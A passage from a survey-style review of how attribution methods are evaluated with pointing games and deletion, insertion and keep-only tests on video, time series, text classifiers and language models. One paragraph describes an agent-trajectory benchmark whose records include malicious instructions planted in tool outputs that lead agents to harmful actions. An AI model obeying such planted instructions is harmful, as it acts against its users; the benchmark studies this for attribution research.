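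In a video test similar to the one with hybrid documents, Bargal and colleagues inserted one action into a video of another, so they knew where each began and ended. Besides pointing, they tested whether the contrastive method could recover the whole interval from its map alone. It could find long actions this way, but not brief ones. When the action lasted 65 of the 128 frames, the method scored 62.0% on a standard detection measure, compared with 35.7% for thresholding the network's probability. For actions of 11 frames, both scored below 5%.

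In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) call the pointing game "subjective" because it relies on human marks. In one of their examples, the smallest region that preserved the prediction for a basketball video was the backboard, not the player. They tested ten methods on two sets of videos. On one set, kitchen videos where the target was an object such as a drawer, no method scored above 10%. Li and colleagues blame small objects, fast camera movement and inaccurate boxes for the low scores.

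The results were very different when the same maps were tested with insertion curves. For one of the two networks, Grad-CAM scored 7.8% in the pointing game on the kitchen videos, but its insertion area was 0.56, compared with 0.17 for random maps. The maps evidently highlighted parts of the video that raised the network's output, even though they seldom pointed at the marked object.

### What must be known about the data

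An evaluator can be sure that a model used the marked part only if they know that nothing outside it reveals the class and that the model is much more accurate than guessing. Sentences with two verbs fail the first condition because the first verb also reveals the number, and the standardised series may fail it too. The object relative clauses may fail the second, since a model that often gets the verb wrong may not be using the subject at all.

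The score expected by chance depends on the number of classes, the length of the window and the usual position of the target, so an evaluator also needs a random control and a counterpart to the image-centre control, such as always choosing the last word or the middle step. A single point must be able to identify the target. If the evidence is the spacing between peaks or the agreement between two distant words, measuring overlap or changing the input works better.

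These conditions also matter for newer uses of the game. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An attribution ranks the earlier steps by their contribution to an action, and the top-ranked step should match the one annotated as the root cause. The benchmark has more than 1,300 records of agents at work, annotated with a language model's help and reviewed by people. Some records contain a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. For these, one can check the answer key by running the agent again without the instruction. If it no longer takes the harmful action, the instruction was needed. For an ordinary task, several earlier steps may each have been enough to prompt the action, and choosing one as the root cause is a judgement much like drawing a box around the person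 in a surfing video.

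## What goes wrong when parts of a time series are suppressed?

Siddiqui and colleagues used a keep-only test instead of the pointing game to compare attributions for time series, and measured the classifier's accuracy. They tested eleven ways of scoring points, including their own method, TSInsight, on eight datasets.

TSInsight uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It produces scores in four steps:

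1. Train a classifier and, separately, an autoencoder on the same series.
2. Place the autoencoder in front of the classifier, so that the classifier receives the reproduced series instead of the original.
3. Leave the classifier unchanged and train the autoencoder further to minimise the loss below.
4. Score each point of a series by the absolute value of the autoencoder's output there.

loss = classification error + γ × (squared difference between input and output) + β × (sum of the output's absolute values)

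The β term pushes the output towards zero wherever the classifier doesn't need the signal, and the γ term keeps the rest close to the original. Siddiqui and colleagues compared their method with ten alternatives: occlusion, gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, a combination of the last two, an earlier autoencoder method, and the size of the input itself. As controls, they also tested the series with random points suppressed and with nothing suppressed. They ran everything five times.

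| Dataset | Steps | Channels | Classes | Accuracy, classifier alone | Accuracy with autoencoder | TSInsight clearly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic anomalies | 50 | 3 | 2 | 98.0% | 98.1% | Yes |
| Handwritten characters | 206 | 3 | 20 | 97.0% | 97.2% | Yes |
| FordA (car sensor) | 500 | 1 | 2 | 91.7% | 93.3% | Yes |
| Fetal heart recordings | 750 | 1 | 42 | 86.0% | 84.1% | Yes |
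| Forest cover | 50 | 10 | 2 | 95.8% | 96.3% | No |
| Electric devices | 50 | 3 | 7 | 65.1% | 65.7% | No |
| WESAD (emotional state) | 700 | 8 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% | No |
| UWave (gestures) | 946 | 1 | 8 | 91.8% | 92.3% | No |

In the 2021 journal version, Siddiqui and colleagues report that TSInsight clearly beat the other methods on four of the eight datasets and was the most competitive method on average. Occlusion, which masked three time steps at once, was one of the strongest competing methods throughout, and they point out that it closely resembles the suppression test.

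### Was the comparison fair?

TSInsight's training also resembles the test. The autoencoder learns to shrink most of the series towards zero while keeping the classifier's answers correct, and the test then measures whether the classifier can answer correctly from a few points. As with AHA, the image method trained on deletion and insertion curves, beating other methods partly shows that the training worked. The autoencoder also learns from the correct labels rather than the classifier's predictions. On six of the eight datasets, the classifier was more accurate with the autoencoder in front of it, which suggests that the autoencoder had learned something about the labels that the classifier alone didn't use. Because the test counts correct answers, this knowledge can also raise TSInsight's score.

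Siddiqui and colleagues tuned γ and β by hand for each dataset, with γ ranging from 0.1 to 4 and β from 0.00001 to 0.001. They tried an automatic rule but found that manual tuning worked better. They describe one setting for each of the methods they compared against, such as a three-step window for occlusion, which is very short for a series of 946 steps.

They ranked every method's scores by absolute value, which penalizes methods that report signs correctly. Suppose three points contribute +3, −4 and +2 to a detector that reports a fault when the sum is above zero. The sum is 1, so it reports a fault. A signed ranking keeps the +3 first and preserves that answer, while a ranking by magnitude keeps the −4 first and reverses it, even though the attribution describes the model perfectly.

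The methods also explained different outputs. Occlusion and the two Grad-CAM variants explained the predicted class, while the gradient methods explained all the classes at once. A reading that raises the output for "fault" by 2 and lowers the output for "normal" by 2 has a large effect on the label but none on the sum of the outputs. If the gradients were summed over classes in this way, the gradient methods were at a disadvantage that came from the summing rather than from the use of gradients.

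Siddiqui and colleagues warn that suppression by itself lowers accuracy unless the signal is already sparse, because the classifier never trained on suppressed series. The signal in the synthetic anomaly data is extremely sparse, since a single odd point makes a whole series anomalous. The classifier should therefore still label a normal series as normal however many of its points are suppressed, unless the gaps themselves look odd. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) tested twelve methods on data of this kind, and all recovered 90% of the classifier's predictions from 1% of the points, so a good result on such data is weak evidence of a method's quality.

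Siddiqui and colleagues don't state which value replaced the suppressed points. They mention zero only as the reference input for integrated gradients. If they used zero, the ranking by input size is the control to compare TSInsight with, because TSInsight's scores come from a reproduction of the input. They didn't run a removal test, so even the four clear wins show only that TSInsight's top points were closer to sufficient than those of the other methods, not that the classifier needed them.

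### Zeros, neighbours and false jumps

Zero is often an ordinary reading in a time series, whereas a grey square in a photograph at least looks like a patch. Suppose an electricity meter records 5, 5, 0, 5, 5 and a model reports a power cut if any reading is zero. The third reading decides the answer, but replacing it with zero changes nothing, so a removal test would find it irrelevant. Every attribution passes a keep-only test, because the model reports a power cut even when all the readings are zero. Standardising the series doesn't solve this, since zero then stands for the average reading, and replacing readings close to the average with zero barely changes them.

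Neighbouring steps often carry the same information. Suppose a thermometer takes a reading every minute, and an alarm goes off if any reading is above 30 degrees. If ten readings in a row are above 30, they are redundant, like the dog detector's two eyes, and removing nine of them has no effect. An occlusion window wide enough to cover all ten would reveal the hot spell, but not where it begins and ends.

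Gaps can also add a signal that was not in the original series. The next table shows this for a constant series of seven readings and a fault detector that sums the absolute differences between neighbouring steps.

| Edit | Resulting series | Detector's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Zero three scattered steps | 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 | 30 |
| Zero three neighbouring steps | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 10 |
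| Interpolate three scattered steps | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

With the same budget in the last three rows, a jagged map, whose highest scores lie far apart, has three times the effect of a smooth one, although neither identifies relevant inputs. For a model that responds to sudden changes, a removal test with zeros therefore favours jagged maps, and a keep-only test may favour smooth ones because they leave fewer edges.

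### Contributions that cancel

In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) identified another problem, which arises when an evaluator removes many points at once. Suppose a model adds up four contributions, +4, −4, +1 and +1, so its output is 2. If an attribution ranks the points by magnitude, the evaluator removes +4 and −4 first, and the output stays at 2. If a poor attribution ranks the two small contributions first, removing them lowers the output to 0, so the poor attribution scores better when the test measures the change in output.

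Jang and colleagues therefore remove the points one at a time and add up the absolute changes. They call the result the cumulative prediction difference, or CPD:

CPD = sum over k = 0, …, K − 1 of |F(input without its top k points) − F(input without its top k + 1 points)|

F is the list of class probabilities, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. For the toy model, which has a single output, CPD is 4 + 4 = 8 for the good ranking and 1 + 1 = 2 for the poor one. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes points in order from the lowest score to the highest, and lower values are better.

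The new measure changed the ranking of methods on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. The classifier uses 48 hours of readings on 32 clinical variables to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent methods designed for time series. Jang and colleagues propose TIMING, a version of integrated gradients that leaves random stretches of the series intact along the path from the blank input.

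| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% (lower is better) | CPD, first 50 points (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by magnitude | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked with signs | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Extrmask beat integrated gradients ranked by magnitude in the first column and lost to it in the second. The gap was even larger for comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when the highest-scored points are removed together. With 20% of the points removed, comprehensiveness was 0.234 for Extrmask and 0.001 for integrated gradients. Ranking integrated gradients with signs, so that evidence for the prediction goes first, gave the best result in the first column. This supports the view that cancellation had hidden what the method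 found.

But the older measure correctly shows whether the output depends on the top points as a group. If +4 and −4 are removed together, the output doesn't change. CPD instead measures how strongly the output reacts at each step of the removal. It also adds every false jump and never subtracts one. For the constant series, zeroing the scattered steps gives a CPD of 30, and zeroing the neighbouring ones gives 10.

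Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative points can inflate CPD. Suppose a model converts a sum of contributions into a probability, which is 50% for a sum of 0, 1.8% for −4 and almost 0% for −8. The contributions are +4, +4, −4 and −4. Removing both positive ones first takes the probability from 50% to 1.8%, to nearly 0%, to 1.8% and back to 50%. These changes add up to a CPD of about 100 percentage points. Alternating the signs moves the probability between 50% and 1.8% four times, for a total of about 193. The order of removal alone nearly doubles the score.

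TIMING had the highest CPD on all six real datasets when zeros replaced the points. Its lead ranged from 110% on simulated boiler data to 1% on freezer data, where the standard errors were far larger than the gap. The scores also depended on the replacement values. On MIMIC-III, integrated gradients scored 0.549 with zeros and 0.243 with averages. It scored higher than GradSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of SHAP values, with zeros and lower with averages, though both gaps were within the standard errors.

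On a synthetic dataset where the inputs that determine the labels are known, CPD and recall of those inputs ranked two methods in opposite order. TIMING had the best CPD, 0.208 against 0.158 for ContraLSP, but ContraLSP had much higher recall, 0.851 against 0.434. Jang and colleagues object that a model need not use the inputs that generated the labels. This is a good objection here because a hidden state selects which of three inputs determines the label at each step, and only that input is counted as correct. The model never receives the state, so it may have to infer it from all three inputs, and a faithful map could mark inputs that are counted as irrelevant.

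### When suppression scores contradict planted patterns

Baer and colleagues compared suppression scores with planted patterns more systematically. Each series had 150 steps of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The two classes differed in the pattern's strength in four of the eight datasets (1 or 2, with a length of 60 steps) and in its length in the other four (30 or 60 steps, with a strength of 2). Baer and colleagues trained two standard networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 series per dataset. Accuracy on the 300 test series was at least 90%, except for one network on one dataset, where it was 72%.

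They computed three attributions (gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion) for every test series and scored each in two ways. The first score measures how well the attribution matches the planted window. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. At each threshold, precision is the share of highlighted steps that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window that is highlighted. The second, the degradation score, is the gap between removing the lowest-scored steps first and removing the highest-scored steps first. They removed as many steps as the planted window contained, replacing them with zeros or with noise like the background.

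The two scores often contradicted each other. The match was better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two scores was between −0.18 and 0.29. The results for ResNet on sine waves of different strength, with noise as the replacement, show the contradiction in detail.

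| Method | Weak wave: match | Weak wave: degradation score | Strong wave: match | Strong wave: degradation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.219 | 0.266 | 0.357 | 0.083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.551 | 0.262 | −0.072 |
| Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.334 | 0.681 | 0.229 |

Every method matched the strong wave better than the weak one, but its degradation score was lower on the strong wave. The ranking of methods also depended on the class, which an average over the two classes would have hidden. On the weak wave, integrated gradients had the worst match and by far the best degradation score. On the strong wave, occlusion ranked first and integrated gradients last on both scores.

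The contradiction largely disappeared with the other network, so it doesn't depend on the data alone. For InceptionTime on the same dataset, the degradation score was higher for the strong wave in five of six comparisons, in agreement with the match. One possible cause, which Baer and colleagues didn't test, is a default class. If a network predicts "strong" for any series that looks unusual, editing a strong series never changes the prediction, whichever steps are edited first, and the degradation score is 0 even for a perfect map.

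The budget may add to the effect in the four datasets where the classes differ in length. In those datasets, the evaluators removed 30 steps from each series in one class and 60 from each series in the other, so a difference between the classes may partly come from how much was removed.

It is also unclear which of the two scores is wrong when they disagree. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their match score assumes a good attribution covers the whole window, while a network may rely on a few informative points. For example, it could distinguish a 30-step plateau from a 60-step one by the distance between the two edges. A faithful map would then mark the edges and miss most of the window. Both scores were low on raised levels, and Baer and colleagues suspect this is why. Much of the variation behind the weak correlations may also be noise, because they compare series of the same class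 in the same dataset, which resemble each other. The reversals in the table are stronger evidence because they affect the choice between methods, which these tests are supposed to inform.

### Benchmarks with different winners

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) found the same conflict in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 70 datasets, most with 50 measurements at each of 50 steps. They added a constant to a block of readings in one class and subtracted it in the other. Because they knew how the background had been generated, they could replace suppressed readings with fresh background values instead of zeros. A fresh value may still not fit the readings next to it if the background varies slowly.

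They tested ten attribution methods on four kinds of network, reporting results only for networks with over 95% accuracy. For one kind, a standard LSTM, masking inputs in the order any method ranked them had almost the same effect as masking them in random order. Many maps found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every measurement at those steps. In most cases, the methods that produced the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall was no sign of a correct map. If a network relied on only a few of the planted readings, a map that found just those few would miss the rest of the block. That would explain the low recall but not the low precision.

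Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification*, criticised this design because a shifted block changes the average of the series, so a network can classify it without learning anything about time. They also objected that the answer key is correct only if the network uses all of the block and nothing else. In their own synthetic data, two of six channels contain a short burst of waves, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. A series with frequencies of 30 and 35 belongs to one class and a series with 30 and 20 to the other, so the network must use both bursts.

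To prepare their networks for suppressed inputs, Turbé and colleagues also replaced up to 80% of the readings in each training batch with random noise, in blocks of up to seven steps. They used the same noise in the suppression test. The networks were therefore trained on similar damage, but the test can still cause a shift in distribution because it replaces points chosen by an attribution, which can form patterns that random blocks rarely do. Turbé and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a fall in the output can't come from such a shift.

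Across three networks and three datasets, Shapley value sampling, a slow method that estimates SHAP values from many random orderings, produced the largest fall or tied for it in eight of nine cases. KernelSHAP did worse than random removal in four of the nine cases in Turbé and colleagues' table, although they write that removing the top-ranked points always caused a larger fall than removing random ones. They also checked the size of the scores, which most suppression tests ignore. If the top points hold 40% of the positive score, removing them should cause 40% of the total fall. None of the methods matched this proportion consistently, so a score twice as large doesn't mean that a point mattered twice as much.

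KernelSHAP did far better in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023). Schlegel and Keim tested seven methods with 16 kinds of replacement, nine for single time steps and seven for whole stretches, and counted how many predictions changed. The three benchmarks by Schlegel and Keim, Turbé and colleagues, and Mercier and colleagues all include FordA, the car sensor data from the TSInsight study, so we can compare KernelSHAP's results on that dataset.

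| Benchmark | Test on FordA | KernelSHAP's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schlegel and Keim | Replace the top-scored stretches with unusually low values and count changed predictions | 2,049 of 3,601 changed, close behind the best method (2,088) |
| Turbé and colleagues | Replace the top-scored points with noise and measure the fall in output | 0.21 to 0.27 on three networks, against 0.18 to 0.25 for random order |
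| Mercier and colleagues | Start from zeros and restore the top-scored points | Needed 90% of the points to recover 90% of the predictions, the worst of twelve methods |

The studies used different networks, so their results can't be compared directly, but the differences between their tests probably matter more. Schlegel and Keim counted a prediction as changed even if up to three quarters of the series had to be replaced to change it, and they had no random control. A method can do well under that rule by breaking up the series. Mercier and colleagues measured how much each attribution map changes from one step to the next. On FordA, KernelSHAP's maps were the most jagged, with an average change of 0.197, compared with 0.054 for occlusion. Replacing scattered steps creates false jumps in the series, which may be what changed the predictions. None of the three studies tested this explanation,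 but replacing steps in random order would have been a simple check.

The top-ranked method also changed with the replacement values within Schlegel and Keim's experiments. On FordA, the gradient method came first with unusually low values, and occlusion came first with zeros. They recommend using several replacements, which seems right, but they deliberately ran the tests on the training data of overfitted networks, to look for shortcuts. On a second car sensor dataset, FordB, accuracy was 99% in training and 70% in testing, and they suspect the network had learned a shortcut. Zeroing enough readings changed nearly all of its predictions, as if it recognised one class by a particular range of values and assigned everything else to the other. If so, the other class would be the kind of default that could distort the degradation score.

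Mercier and colleagues used 100 test series per dataset, or about five per class for the handwritten characters. For the same method, the share of points needed to recover 90% of the predictions varied widely between datasets. Shapley value sampling needed 9% on gestures, the best result of the twelve, but 68% on brain recordings of people looking at faces, where guided backpropagation needed 2%. On three datasets, some methods produced higher accuracy when the points they had ranked as unimportant were restored first. Mercier and colleagues conclude that no method is best on all counts and that the choice should depend on the use. This conclusion fits the other benchmarks better than any of the study's rankings do.

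### A limited claim about sales forecasts

A claim from a suppression test can be useful if it stays close to what the test measured. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) tested attributions for a network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90, for 174,685 combinations of shop and product. Kechyn drew 30 of these series at random, without favouring products that sell well or are often on promotion, and ran deletion and insertion tests on each. The tests measured the size of the change in the forecast, with a random order of removal or restoration as the control.

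The attribution order beat the random order by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion. Both gaps were statistically significant and remained so when Kechyn repeated the tests with five different random samples of reference inputs. But the gaps varied across series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If they followed a normal distribution, the attribution order would do worse than the random order on nearly one series in five for deletion and more than one in four for insertion.

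Kechyn therefore claims only that the method is faithful across a population of series, and warns against assuming that it explains every series equally well. Kechyn also limits the claim to the model. A high score for promotions means that the forecast relies on the promotion signal, not that promotions raise sales.

Even this claim may be slightly too broad. The paper's proposed explanation method reveals named groups of inputs, such as the recent trend or promotions, in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes. The suppression tests rank single positions, apparently by SHAP scores, so they support those scores more directly than they support the grouped explanation. A ranking by sales volume, the counterpart of the input-magnitude control, would also have been useful because days without sales are common in these data.

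## How are suppression tests run on text and language models?

Blanking part of a time series can create a jump that was not in the data, and removing a word can create a statement that was not in the text. There are four common ways to remove a word, shown here for "not" in "The film was not good":

| Way of removing "not" | What the model receives | Length and positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete it | "The film was good" | One word shorter, and "good" moves up a place |
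| Swap in a mask token | A placeholder between "was" and "good" | Unchanged |
| Zero its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) | A list of zeros between "was" and "good" | Unchanged |
| Block attention to it | The whole sentence, but the other words can't draw on "not" | Unchanged |

Deleting a word leaves only real words but can make the sentence ungrammatical, as when deleting "good" leaves "The film was not". Models like BERT were trained to fill in masked words, so they have been trained on mask tokens, but most models that write text have not. Nearly all models were trained without lists of zeros as input. Attention has to be blocked in every layer, because otherwise the word's information can reach a neighbouring word in an early layer and spread from there.

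Suppose a classifier gives the sentence a 95% probability of being negative. Deleting "not" might lower this to 3%, while masking it might lower it to 55%. Deletion causes the larger drop because it turns the sentence into a claim that the film was good, which the classifier correctly scores as positive. The output does depend on "not", but the 92-point drop doesn't measure how much evidence was withheld. A keep-only test has the same problem. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show a film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several attribution methods marked "positive" but missed the words before it. Kept alone, "positive" suggests the opposite of the review.

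Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked tokens instead of deleting them because a text's length can itself be a clue to its class.

### Text classifiers

The standard protocol of the early 2020s came from the ERASER benchmark, which defined comprehensiveness (a removal test) and sufficiency (a keep-only test) for text. DeYoung and colleagues averaged scores over fixed percentages of the words. They also proposed removing or keeping a single number of words for each dataset, equal to the average number that people had marked as evidence. As a control, they ordered the words randomly and averaged the results over ten runs.

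The number of tokens a fixed percentage covers depends on the length of the text. The medical articles in ERASER average 4,761 tokens, so a budget of 1% covers about 48. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, another ERASER dataset, average 16 tokens, so budgets of 1% and 5% both come to less than one token. On these short texts, attention did worse than the random order on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

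ERASER also measured how well each method's scores matched the words people had marked. On film reviews, attention matched them best, with 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But LIME did better than attention on both suppression measures, so localisation and suppression can rank methods differently for text too.

Madsen and colleagues adapted ROAR, which retrains the model after each removal, to text. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an attribution ranks "great" first and "movie" second, ROAR masks those two words, but a new model can still learn the sentiment from "liked". The attribution then looks bad even if the original model relied only on "great". Their version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the attribution each time:

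1. Train a model and score the words in every text.
2. Mask the highest-scored tenth.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and score the remaining words with it.
4. Mask the next tenth, and repeat until everything is masked.

Once "great" has gone, the new model has to use "liked", so a faithful method should mark it next. The result is a curve of performance against the share masked, which the study summarises as:

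score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

A score of 0% is no better than random masking, and a negative score is worse. The study covered eight datasets and two models, an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Three of the datasets show how much the results varied:

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
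| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 18.7% | 50.7% | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 3.1% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| bAbI-2 (artificial puzzles) | 66.3% | 57.8% | 34.6% | 42.0% |

On SNLI, integrated gradients scored worse than random masking with the LSTM but better than every other method with RoBERTa. On the puzzles, the plain gradient beat integrated gradients with both models, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method for all text.

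As with ROAR, the mask can reveal the class. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive. RoBERTa's performance on one set of puzzles rose slightly when 60% of the words were masked. Because the model is retrained, the test evaluates a method on a type of model and a task, not one heatmap for one trained classifier. It is practical only for models that take little compute to retrain.

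### The likelihood of a whole answer

A classifier returns one output, but a language model writes an answer of many tokens, choosing each one after reading those before it. Evaluators usually keep the original answer, alter the input, and compute how likely the model would be to write the same answer again. The likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so many studies use the geometric mean instead. For an answer of n tokens y₁, …, yₙ and an altered input X′,

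normalised likelihood = exp[(1/n) × the sum over t of log p(yₜ | X′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.405 and the normalised likelihood is 0.74. If an edit lowers the first probability to 0.05, the product falls tenfold and the normalised likelihood falls to 0.34. In an answer of 100 tokens, the same tenfold fall in one token's probability would lower the normalised likelihood by only about 2%. The normalised likelihood of a long answer may therefore barely change when a decisive fact is lost.

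The formula also holds the earlier part of the answer fixed. Suppose a model is given a photo of a road sign and writes "The sign shows 40, so the limit is 40." If the sign is blurred, the first "40" becomes unlikely, but the second is still easy to predict because it follows the first. An evaluator who scores only the final "40" would conclude that the sign hardly matters, even though the model wouldn't have written either number without it. Scoring with a fixed prefix measures only what the input adds to the text already written. Measuring the total effect requires letting the model write a new answer and then deciding whether two differently worded answers agree.

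Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, used perplexity, which is 1 divided by the normalised likelihood, to test attributions for models that answer questions about images. They argue that accuracy is a poor measure of open-ended answers, and that a language model used as a judge can introduce bias and usually gives only a yes or no. They replaced 0% to 90% of the pixels with the average colour, divided each perplexity by its value for the intact image, and took the area under the curve.

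If the edits had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. With LLaVA-1.5 on a set of questions about photographs, all eight attribution methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, so removing them barely raised perplexity on average. With Florence-2 on ImageNet, all eight scored below 0.9, so the edits made the answer slightly more likely. These two rankings of the methods are therefore weak evidence of which pixels the models needed. Bousselham and colleagues also scored the correct answer instead of the model's answer, so when the two differ, the test applies to an answer the model didn't give.

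### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests use soft masking, which avoids a sharp cut between kept and removed words by treating each attribution score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. In the keep-only version, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and has it replaced with zeros otherwise. In the removal version, the same word keeps its embedding 20% of the time. The evaluator then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when every word is blanked.

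Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. Suppose two methods rank the ten words of a review identically, but one gives scores that average 0.8 and the other gives scores that average 0.2. On average, the keep-only test keeps eight words for the first method and two for the second, and the removal test removes the same numbers. The method with higher scores therefore has an advantage in both tests.

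Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each attribution so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the m words:

(1/m) × the sum over i of sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = 1/2, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which are in the same order but average 0.53. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

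Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time. The table shows keep-only results on film reviews. The uncorrected results are for Llama, while the corrected ranks are for both models and also include ReAGent. Value zeroing blanks one word's internal representation at a time. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention.

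| Method | Words kept on average | Uncorrected score | Uncorrected rank (of 8) | Corrected ranks (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 9 and 9 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8 | 2 and 1 |

Random scores had ranked second only because they kept the most words. The two methods that had kept the fewest words moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

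Huang and Chan also report that Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected removal test with both models, but this result is less secure. With one model, the average depends on a set of yes-or-no questions where Grad-ELLM scored 2.4. A score above 1 means that blanking part of the text moved the output further than blanking all of it, which more likely reflects disruption than a good explanation. Without that dataset, attention, value zeroing and a third method have better averages than Grad-ELLM. With the other model, random scores beat every method on a set of single-sentence reviews. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses based on its results on these same measures.

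A second version of the test stores the attention weights from the intact text and reuses them on the altered text. This way, the output can change only because the words' content is missing, not because the model shifts its attention to other words. In this version, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine on the removal test with one model and stayed first with the other. Both versions give information about the model, but only the one that recomputes attention shows what the model would do with the altered text.

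### Reasoning about images

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, tested attributions for models that reason in writing about an image before they answer. The model wrote its reasoning and answer to each question once, and the researchers kept this text fixed for all later measurements. They then ranked the pieces of the image, or of the image and question together, and altered them in up to 20 equal groups. They replaced parts of the image with blurred copies and words of the question with a padding token, and measured the normalised likelihood of the fixed text.

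Their method, VTRACE, adds up contributions along every chain of tokens from the input through the reasoning to the answer. It had the best insertion and deletion areas of eight methods on all six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model. FlashTrace follows such chains for only a few steps, and ReAGent replaces words with plausible alternatives. The areas below are averages over the six benchmarks.

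| Method | Image only: insertion (higher is better) | Image only: deletion (lower) | Image and question: insertion (higher) | Image and question: deletion (lower) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

The comparison is fair in that every method explained the same frozen text. VTRACE led whether the model's answer was right or wrong, and in nearly all comparisons on three other models. One step of VTRACE resembles the test, because it blanks the image or the text and measures how far the likelihood of the frozen text falls, then uses the result to set the balance between the two. But leaving this step out changed the joint insertion area only from 0.610 to 0.602 and the deletion area from 0.187 to 0.200, so it explains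 little of the lead. Following only direct contributions, without the chains, lowered the insertion area to 0.470.

The main gap in the reported comparisons is the lack of a random order. One can't assume that chance is 0.5, because ReAGent's joint areas would then be worse than chance on insertion and better than chance on deletion. The likelihood evidently falls early and recovers late for a poor ranking, and only a random order would show how early and how late.

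Two processing steps also remove information. Yuan and colleagues rescale each curve so that the intact input scores 1 and the fully altered input scores 0. A drop in likelihood from 0.80 to 0.78 when the image is blurred therefore spans the same range as a drop from 0.80 to 0.10. They also prevent each deletion curve from rising, so a temporary drop counts as a lasting one. If the rescaled values are 1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, the 0.7 and 0.5 both become 0.4, and the area shrinks from 0.525 to 0.425. A separate problem is that the reasoning text is fixed, so once it has described the image, the rest of the text may be easy to predict without the image.

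### Removing whole passages

Many language models answer from documents supplied with the question, so the parts to remove can be sentences or passages instead of words. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete whole sentences and measure the fall in the log-probability of a chosen statement, with the answer up to that point held fixed:

top-k drop = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the k highest-scored sentences)

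Deleting one sentence at a time is the best possible method for k = 1, but it requires running the model once for every sentence. ContextCite instead deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model with mostly zero weights to the results. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across three datasets and two models, it matched or beat attention, gradients and text similarity. Attention came close with one model but did poorly with the other.

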